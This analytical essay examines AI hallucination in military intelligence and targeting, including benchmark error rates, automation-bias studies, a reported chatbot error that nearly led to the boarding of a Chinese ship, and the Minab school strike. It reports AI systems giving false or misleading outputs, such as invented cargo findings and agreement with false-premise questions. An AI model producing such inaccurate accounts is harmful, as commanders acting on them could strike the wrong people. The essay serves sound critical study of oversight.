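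Long answers add another complication, because a model can get nearly every claim right and still often produce a reply with an error in it. Aigazine, a news site, relayed OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, on prompts that imitated real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of claims were wrong, but 5.8% of replies contained at least one major error. If errors fall independently, that is what one would expect from replies with seven or eight claims each. A target folder with 40 claims would then have a

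1 − 0.992⁴⁰ ≈ 27%

chance of containing at least one false one. Errors probably cluster in the harder folders, which would lower that figure, but a reader who hears "99% accurate" is unlikely to expect anything close to it.

### Working from documents

An analyst on a classified network would seldom need a model to recall facts, and would more often have it summarize reports that the analyst supplied or a search found. The summary test that Bang and colleagues cited is closer to this work. Models summarize news articles, and a program trained for the purpose checks whether each summary is consistent with its article. In December 2024 the hallucination rate was 1.5% for GPT-4o, 3.9% for Llama 3.1 405B and 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some very small models had rates above 25%.

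Models have improved at recall since then and may well have improved at this too. But news articles are easy to summarize, because each one usually tells one story and an editor has already removed the contradictions.

The models of that period had more trouble answering questions from supplied documents. The ANAH 2.0 test gives a model accurate reference material and checks each sentence of its answer. The best open model hallucinated in about 5% of sentences. The worst did so in 58%, mostly because of problems with language.

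Some newer benchmarks penalize invented facts more heavily. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test by the software company Harvey, with 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Judges check each piece of work against the source documents. A single material hallucination means no credit, even if the work meets every other requirement, which is close to the standard a commander should apply to a target folder.

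### What reduces the errors

Retrieval is the most obviously helpful measure, because a model that has the relevant passages has less need to guess. GPT-4o's rates of 45% from memory and 1.5% on summaries roughly indicate how much supplied text can help. However, the two tasks differ in other ways, and copying from a known article is easier than finding the right one.

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination, but they warn that it doesn't eliminate the problem. When the search finds nothing, a model that learned to guess will still tend to guess. Search also does little to help a model that misreads or miscounts the material it is given. In the warehouse case, retrieval would find all forty reports, but the model still wouldn't have an answer.

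That gap is where abstention helps. Developers can train a model to say that it doesn't know, or instruct it to answer only above a stated confidence. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, in versions of the same size, show what this can be worth. On the Wikipedia questions, the older version declined 52% of the time and the newer one 20%. Per 100 questions, the more cautious version gave 18 wrong answers instead of 40, and 30 right answers instead of 40. It gave up 10 right answers to avoid 22 wrong ones, an excellent trade for a targeting cell and a poor one for a pub quiz. (The two versions differ in more than caution, so not all of the change is due to it.)

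A model can reliably decline to answer when it is unsure only if its confidence reflects its accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that later training can weaken this match. Training a model to be more helpful can therefore make it worse at recognizing when it is guessing.

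Citations make invented facts easier to find, and a program can do much of the checking. To grade long answers, Bang and colleagues had one model split each answer into separate claims, searched Wikipedia for the five passages most similar to each claim, and had a model judge whether those passages supported it. On average, the passages supported about 71% of GPT-4o's claims, the best result of the 13 models. A classified system could run the same procedure on its own reports and flag unsupported claims for an analyst.

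A linked passage can still be irrelevant or differ slightly in meaning from the sentence that cites it. Links also don't prevent errors caused by outdated data.

A second model can check the first one's answer against the source. Bang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to mark the short answers against reference answers, and its verdicts were correct about 95.6% of the time. Suppose a checker that good reads 1,000 sentences from target folders, 20 of them invented, and is equally accurate on true and false ones. It would catch about 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 43 true sentences. The analyst would have about 62 sentences to look up instead of 1,000, but would miss about one invented sentence.

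That is a large gain for little work. It would be smaller in practice, because checking a summary against forty reports is harder than checking a short answer against a reference answer.

Asking the same model again takes even less effort. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, so anyone who compared them would have known it was guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that use this kind of disagreement to detect hallucinations. Repeating the question works less well when a model makes the same mistake every time. In the letter-counting test, a user who asked twice could easily have got "2" both times.

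These measures work best together, but multiplying their success rates would be a mistake because they aren't independent. The checks will probably all catch an invented fact that contradicts every document, but they may all miss a plausible one that fits the rest of the file.

### Fragmentary, contradictory and deceptive reports

These tests used encyclopedia pages, news stories, professional knowledge and ordinary chats. Intelligence reports are different because they often leave out the fact that matters, contradict one another, or repeat what an enemy wanted the reader to believe. ARMOR 2025 did use military documents, but only public rulebooks.

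FaithEval, a 2024 test that Bang and colleagues review, comes closer. It has about 4,900 problems, each with a passage and a question, and alters the passages in three ways that match the three problems of intelligence work.

When a passage didn't contain the answer, the correct reply was "unknown", but models often gave a confident wrong answer. This reduced their performance by 13.6% to 68.4%, depending on the model. The warehouse case is almost exactly the same. A rate of 1.5% on news articles is a poor guide to such cases because summarizing news never requires the model to notice that the main fact is missing.

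In other problems, different documents support different answers. Models had particular trouble when the contradiction was subtle. An analyst would want to see both versions and their sources, so a summary that gives only one can do harm even if it invents nothing.

The remaining passages in FaithEval contain false statements, and the test marks a model as correct if it answers from the passage anyway. Models often answered from common knowledge instead and lost points. This scoring can reward the wrong behavior when a report is deceptive, since a model with a perfect score would repeat whatever an enemy had planted in the file. A model with a poor score might catch the lie, but it might also override a true report because the news in it was surprising. FaithEval doesn't measure whether a model gives the reply an analyst needs, which would state the claim, name the report it came from, and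 mention that other evidence disagrees.

The theory has the same limitation. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, notes that their framework has no notion of truth beyond the documents. It counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the body of text from which the training material comes, and as a hallucination if it doesn't. By this definition, a model that repeats a planted lie from its training files isn't hallucinating, even though a false report of rockets in the warehouse would put the people there in just as much danger.

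Training the model on the classified archive, so that secret facts are no longer rare in its training data, could increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which further training on new information reduced hallucination at first and later increased it. Many facts in an archive would also appear only once, which is what leads models to guess. Retrieval from the archive is probably safer, and it also lets people remove reports that turn out to be false.

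The wording of an analyst's question can also affect how often a model makes errors. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview would go along with questions that assume something false, and *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports an honesty rate of 80%. An analyst looking for targets will ask many such questions, like the one about the warehouse's munitions, so a model's error rate in a targeting cell could be well above its rate on neutral questions, even with the same files.

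An error rate of a few percent or less seems plausible when a modern model summarizes a clean, complete set of reports. When a model has to answer a leading question from a file that lacks the crucial fact, the rate could be in the tens of percent based on the 2024 results, though newer models may do much better. The researchers' warning concerns the second situation, which the public benchmarks with the newest results measure least well.

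## Whether people catch the errors in time

A model's false statement does harm only if somebody acts on it, so the harm depends largely on how early people notice the error. In September 2026, CNN reported a case in which the US military noticed an error after its planes had taken off.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen reported this on 18 September, citing anonymous sources.

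The incident began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The underlying intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (2026). The chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings", according to CNN, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Open-source intelligence is publicly available, while signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The chatbot drew the wrong conclusion about the cargo from this combined material.

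The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Schuler (2026) wrote in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

The military planned to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then called the operation off.

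The details don't all rest on the same number of people. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage in which CNN attributed them:

| Detail | Sources CNN cited |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military planes were in the air | Two: one of the two above and "another source" |
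| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Officials looked deeper and found the chatbot's error | No number given |

It is unclear whether "another source" is one of the original four. Some retellings make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources.

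The line about almost starting a war is one person's judgement. CNN wrote more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiraling into armed conflict. There is a precedent from 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, though how much more is a guess.

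### The official response

Raw Story reported that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific initially declined to comment to CNN, but most other outlets, including Geo News in *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), reported that they did not respond.

Later the same day, a Defense Department official said that the department does not comment on "specific intelligence reports, alleged operational planning, or ongoing military assessments" (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). According to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), an official added that the Pentagon remained committed to rigorously verifying all intelligence and responsibly integrating new technology. By then, the command in Hawaii had not given Europa Press a statement, and Beijing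 had not responded publicly.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. That is little evidence of whether the story is true, since the policy of not commenting would apply either way. On the day the story came out, President Trump barred CNN and two other news organizations from the White House for what he called fake news, but he did not say whether this article was a reason.

### Other cases

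CNN's sources said AI errors similar to the ship case had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community as the technology spread, according to Geo News. They also said pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept a chatbot's conclusions without enough checking. But the retellings of CNN's report give no number, date or description of any other case, so we can't estimate from them how common these errors are.

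The sources also said that organizations use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. One told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." According to Ornedo, Cohen said on air that another source had complained of "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or fratricide.

### What is still unknown

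Several missing facts would change the lesson of the episode.

- *The model.* Nobody has reported whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Mehta. It is also unclear whether the analyst used the same tool to write the report as to analyse the manifest.
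- *The network.* A chatbot that could search secret signals intelligence was presumably running on a classified network. If the analyst instead pasted secret material into a tool on an unclassified one, that would have been a serious security breach as well. The available accounts do not settle this.
- *The ship.* CNN did not name it, and could not determine what it was carrying. Machine parts with both civilian and nuclear uses would make the error much easier to understand than a cargo of rice would.
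- *The kind of error.* The chatbot may have invented the components outright, misread an ambiguous entry on the manifest, or repeated a false claim from a public website. Only an invention would be a hallucination in the strict sense. Three senators who asked for an investigation called it a "potential AI-hallucination", according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).
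- *The catch.* No account explains what made officials look again. They might have followed a routine check that applies to every boarding, or one officer might have had a doubt.

The last gap matters most for this dispute because a routine check would probably catch the next error of this kind too, while someone who just happened to doubt this one might miss the next.

### Did human review work?

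Defenders of the Pentagon's position can point out that officials examined the false report and stopped the operation, and that the planes returned without anyone being hurt. Humans made the final decision, as Admiral Cooper promised they would, and it was the right one.

The preparations don't prove negligence either. A ship at sea can reach a port or leave the area, so a commander who waits for certainty before launching aircraft may lose the chance to act. Getting a boarding party ready while somebody else checks the intelligence can be sensible. If that is what happened, the process worked as intended, though the last-minute cancellation meant some fuel was wasted.

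The other reading begins with the analyst, who was working on the manifest and could presumably have checked the chatbot's answer against it, but instead gave the answer to AI for formatting. Someone then released the report, readers across the military accepted it, and planners based an operation on it. Officials found that AI had helped write the report only when they investigated further just before the operation, which suggests that the people preparing to board had not known.

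The second reading fits the reported facts better. If officials had been checking the intelligence in parallel from the start, they would probably have learned before the planes took off how it was produced. But this conclusion rests on a few sentences of anonymous testimony, and a full timeline could reverse it.

One success is also very weak evidence of how reliable the last check is. A check that stops 99% of false reports would almost certainly have stopped this one, but a check that stops only half of them would still have had a 50% chance of doing so. To know how reliable the check is, somebody would need to count the false reports that got through.

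The ship was also probably an easier case than most. A plan to board a Chinese vessel over nuclear weapons is serious enough that senior people want to know where the claim came from. A warehouse on a list of several hundred targets would get much less scrutiny. Sailors who boarded the ship would have opened the containers and discovered the mistake, though perhaps only after a fight. A missile strike on the warehouse could destroy the evidence that the report was wrong.

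### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Psychologists measured it decades before chatbots. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, from 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right.

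When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without any aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases. The analyst seems to have made this second kind of mistake, acting on a wrong recommendation with better evidence in view.

Training may not be enough to make people catch AI errors. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

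The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. This gap of about 12 points is an average over all six cases. If the three cases with errors caused all of it, scores on those fell by about 23 points. The doctors were qualified, working on problems in their own field, and free to ignore the advice. But those given the errors still scored 73%, so they must have rejected or corrected many of them.

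The task most like an intelligence analyst's comes from management consulting. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes experiments with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. In one task, consultants received a spreadsheet that seemed to point to one answer and interview notes that showed, on careful reading, that answer was wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those who used GPT-4. Those who had also received an overview of how to use the tool were at the lower end of that range.

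Graders also tended to rate the AI users' recommendations as better written and better argued, even when they were wrong. This is why the second use of AI in the ship case is so troubling. Good formatting and confident prose used to be weak evidence that someone had spent time on a report, but a chatbot can produce both even when nobody has.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably read the interview notes correctly. But the experiments tested how people respond when a model is wrong, and there is no strong reason to expect them to respond better when errors are rarer.

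People may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found this pattern in visual search in their 2005 paper *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects, much as airport staff screen bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

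Suppose reviewers of intelligence reports behaved the same way. If 10% of 1,000 reports were false, they would face 100 false reports and miss 16. With a better model that got only 1% wrong, they would face 10 and miss 3. The better model is still clearly worth having, but it is ten times as accurate and the number of errors that get through falls only by a factor of about five. (Reading is not the same as looking for a hammer in a suitcase, so the real factor could be quite different.)

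Automation bias seems to vary with people's experience of AI. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a military version of these experiments with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

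This result is awkward for the Pentagon, which has given chatbots to more than a million people and trained few of them. Many of those users probably know a little about AI. But the participants were members of the public, and a soldier who identifies aircraft for a living might respond differently.

Having a person in the process sometimes helps. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer therefore adds the most by having information the model lacks, such as what is really written on a manifest.

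None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts working with a language model on secret reports. They show that skilled people accept wrong advice often enough to matter, but the share of errors caught in a targeting cell could be well above or below any of the figures here.

### What makes review effective

AI tends to leave reviewers less time for each report by raising the number they have to check. So a headquarters that speeds up its analysts has to add reviewers or accept weaker review. Adding them may be hard. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Speaking after the Minab strike, he still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify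 its intelligence.

Extra time does little to help reviewers who don't have the original sources. From the finished report alone, they can check only whether it is clear and plausible, as the report about the ship presumably was. With the manifest, they could check whether it mentions the components. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, provides some experimental support for this. In the experiment, 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. They relied on its answers more when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong, and relied less on wrong answers when it supplied sources.

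The ship case adds a difficulty because the chatbot combined public and secret material in a single conclusion. Anyone checking it would have to separate the two again, and might not have permission to read all of the secret material. It would help if reports marked which statements came from the manifest, which came from intercepts, and which the model had inferred. This would slightly extend Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American agencies' standard for analysis, which already requires analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements.

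Labeling AI-written text takes even less effort. If the report had stated on its first page that a chatbot identified the cargo, somebody might have asked for the manifest days earlier. But as more analysts use AI, readers will skip a general notice that appears on nearly every report. They also won't be able to tell from it whether AI corrected the spelling or supplied the main finding.

More specific warnings work better. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to compare products with the help of a language model that was sometimes wrong. People relied too much on the wrong information. When the researchers coloured the parts of the answer where the model had low confidence, people spotted substantially more of the errors and made better decisions. The method fails when a model is confident and wrong, so it could supplement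 reading the sources but not replace it.

Catching errors also requires a checker who doesn't depend on the same output, and adding people does not guarantee one. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues repeated their simulator experiment with crews of two in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* The crews followed the automated aid's wrong advice, and overlooked events it failed to report, as often as people working alone. Warning participants about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed unreported events.

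In the ship case, an independent check would mean giving a second analyst the manifest and the intercepts, but not the chatbot's answer or the finished report, and asking what the cargo was. If the second analyst didn't mention nuclear components, the two analysts would have to work out why.

A fresh reading takes too long to do for every report, but it is practical for the few that could lead to the use of force. If 20 out of 1,000 reports a month fall into that group and each fresh reading takes four hours, the total is 80 hours, or half of one analyst's working month. That is very little work compared with launching aircraft and a boarding party at the wrong ship.

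In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, another paper from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A commander could get some of this effect by requiring a named person to sign that they had opened the sources behind each claim used to justify a boarding or a strike. That person would have to sign before the planes took off and have the power to keep them on the ground.

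## Whether AI-assisted targeting makes more mistakes than what it replaces

Military staffs chose wrong targets long before they had language models. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still had the embassy at its old address. Showing that AI makes targeting worse therefore requires comparing how often such mistakes happen with and without it, and one wrongful strike prepared with AI isn't enough. The war with Iran is the obvious place to look, because American forces used AI more heavily there than in any earlier campaign.

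### What Maven does and what Claude added

Before the Maven Smart System, targeting staff spent most of their time collecting information from separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, put the share at 97%, with 3% left for analysis, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven puts the information on one map. By 2024 US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite or drone picture. A user can select the target, compare the aircraft and missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result on the same screen.

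Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. CSIS reports that language models let analysts question Maven in ordinary language, suggest courses of action, and look for patterns in thousands of image detections. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more modest job, scanning and summarizing relevant documents. An anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. Nobody has published the measurements behind either number.

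Accounts differ on whether Claude also proposed targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day of the war. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type and rank them by importance. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", and that it works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, likewise said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the language models sped up the process but didn't find the targets.

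Some of this may be a difference in wording, since a model that ranks someone else's list could fit either description. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Maven's peak daily use rose about 45-fold during the air war, to roughly 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The Pentagon declined to give examples of what people used the models for.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

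On 8 April the White House said more than 13,000 targets had been struck in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. More than 1,000 were struck in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement he said the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on which step is measured.

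How much time this left for checking depends on the number of people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, and the old cell had more than 2,000. Suppose that everyone in a cell works 12 hours a day and does nothing except check targets. The working time available for each target is then:

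| People checking | At 342 targets a day | At 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | 70 hours | 24 hours |

Neither row describes the war with Iran. Centcom surely had more than 20 people on the job, but they had other work to do, and nobody has published how many of them checked targets. Staff had also compiled much of the list over many years, so they could have checked the fixed sites well before the war. Forty-two minutes would be enough to open the reports behind one summary, but not to request a new satellite image and wait for it.

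Final approval is a tighter bottleneck. One officer approving every target without sleeping would have had about four minutes for each on average, and 86 seconds on the first day. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the time available for review "exceedingly small" and expects mistakes as a result. He gives no figure for the time or the mistakes.

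### The strike on the school in Minab

The worst known mistake of the war happened on its first day, Saturday 28 February 2026, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Associated Press reconstructed the morning in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and the teachers phoned parents asking them to collect their children early. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after driving off.

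*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

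Counts of the dead vary. Airwars spent months checking identities and named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, though a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent says state media reported 182 dead, including 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars' count is the best available minimum because it consists of names. Iran's government kept most foreign reporters out and used the deaths as propaganda, but its figure of 168 matches the top of Airwars' range.

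### The note that never reached the target database

The American target database still listed the building as a naval facility, which one of CNN's sources, quoted by The New Arab, called "obviously old info." The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry, so the people who prepared the target did not know it was a school. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and a congressional watchdog pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

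Another Pentagon list, the no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, could have stopped the strike. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that helped update the list, told the Associated Press that people there knew it was out of date and that Hegseth's cuts to the office ended the updates. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

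In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that ordinary human error probably had. But by September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review had told Bloomberg that Maven took the mislabelled site from military records and recommended it for attack, and that some Centcom staff trusted its recommendations too much. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that some of those staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

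These accounts are compatible. The label was wrong before Maven used it, but people who thought the software would catch stale records had less reason to look for them. All of this comes from anonymous officials, and none has described what, if anything, Claude did with this target.

A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. That division of labour is reasonable if the customer knows about it. Some Centcom staff apparently didn't know, so they were relying on a check that nobody was doing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. His answer fits Anthropic's statement in court that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models.

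The Pentagon has not released its findings on the Iran school strike. Investigators submitted them to Centcom in April, according to CNN, and Admiral Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). President Trump said in early summer, "I don't think it was us." Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor found the results still unpublished on 26 November. In 2021, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

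### A stale record, not an invented one

If the reports are right, the school in Minab was struck because a database still listed a naval facility that no longer existed. In that case, people are wrong to cite the strike as proof that chatbots invent targets. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) declined to attribute the strike to any AI system because the public evidence was insufficient, and there is still too little evidence to attribute it to a language model.

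The case is better evidence of over-reliance. As with the report about the Chinese ship, people acted on a finished product when better evidence was available. The legal site Lawfare argues that AI can magnify old sources of error as well as create new ones, and outdated database entries are a good example of an old source. Somebody may have time to order a new picture of each target when there are 30 a day, but at 1,000 a day the outdated entries go through unchecked with the rest.

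The role of speed in the strike on this particular building is less clear. Reviewers missed the wrong label several times in peacetime, when nobody was in a hurry. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but with only old information they had little reason to doubt it. Formal vetting of the intelligence is optional, and nobody has established whether Centcom carried it out. A slower campaign would have given people more chances to catch the error, but they had already missed several.

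### Whether better AI would have caught it

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. People overlooked small changes in satellite images and information anyone could find online. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare every target with a public service such as Google Maps and send any mismatches to a person.

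That check seems to require little work. If it flagged 5% of the 13,000 targets, nearly all of them false alarms, staff would have 650 sites to review, or about 17 a day. At an hour each, that is work for roughly two analysts, who could have started early because most of the fixed sites were on the list before the war. The closed networks are not a serious obstacle, because Manson says Maven can take in public data once somebody has authorized the feed.

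The argument is strong, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "more AI". Comparing coordinates with a map of schools doesn't require a language model, and programmers could have written software to do it 20 years ago. A model could have been more useful for finding the analyst's note, since it can read free text in bulk, but somebody would first have had to connect it to the system that held the note. A modern model might also fail to recognize the school from the air. In the Vals AI study, Claude Opus 5.5 marked it as a target in more than two thirds of trials.

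Centcom's Maven system did not catch the error in February, although it was already the Pentagon's most advanced targeting software and some of its users believed it was doing this job. People who say that AI would have caught the error are probably right that somebody could have built a tool that would.

### How often people get it wrong

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile missed another American jet by one or two plane lengths. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigation found that the ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis in Yemen. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing, and the people on watch didn't know it. The ship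 had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. Crew members either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators called the captain's decision to shoot "neither responsible nor prudent".

No language model played any part in that, but the crew wasn't working without machines either. The ship's combat system is highly automated, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting its deficiencies. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was also using an earlier version of that system when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Both crews had minutes to decide, while the planners of the Minab strike had years. These cases show that trained people make terrible mistakes under pressure, but not how often they do.

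The best source on how often targeting went wrong before AI assistance is probably *The Uncounted*, a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied about one in 157. In roughly half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby, and many of those strikes appeared to result from poor or outdated intelligence. That would mean about one strike in ten hit a plainly wrong target.

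This is one region in one war, and finding no visible target months later does not prove there never was one. But if the true rate was anywhere near 10%, an AI system could make many mistakes and still be an improvement on the old way of targeting. The gap between one in five and one in 157 also means nobody should compare AI with the military's own count of its past errors.

AI and human analysts have been compared directly on one narrow skill, recognizing objects in images. Livingstone reports Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are hard to reconcile with Stanley's claim that AI is often more accurate than an analyst alone, although the software has had two years to improve. They also don't measure the accuracy of language models.

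### What the capability tests measure

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (10 September 2026) tested newer models on skills that intelligence staff use to find people. In one test, models had to work out where 6,000 social media photographs, some of them outdoor shots, were taken, without a search tool. The median error was 37 km for Claude Mythos Preview and 181 km for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had no human results for these photos, so it used scores from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Street View scene, as a comparison. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, even though they could turn and move around.

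By that rough comparison, the best model is better than the best people. But Mythos Preview placed only 23.7% of the photos within one kilometre, and in Minab a school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base. A model could beat every human at this game and still not help decide which of two neighbouring buildings to hit.

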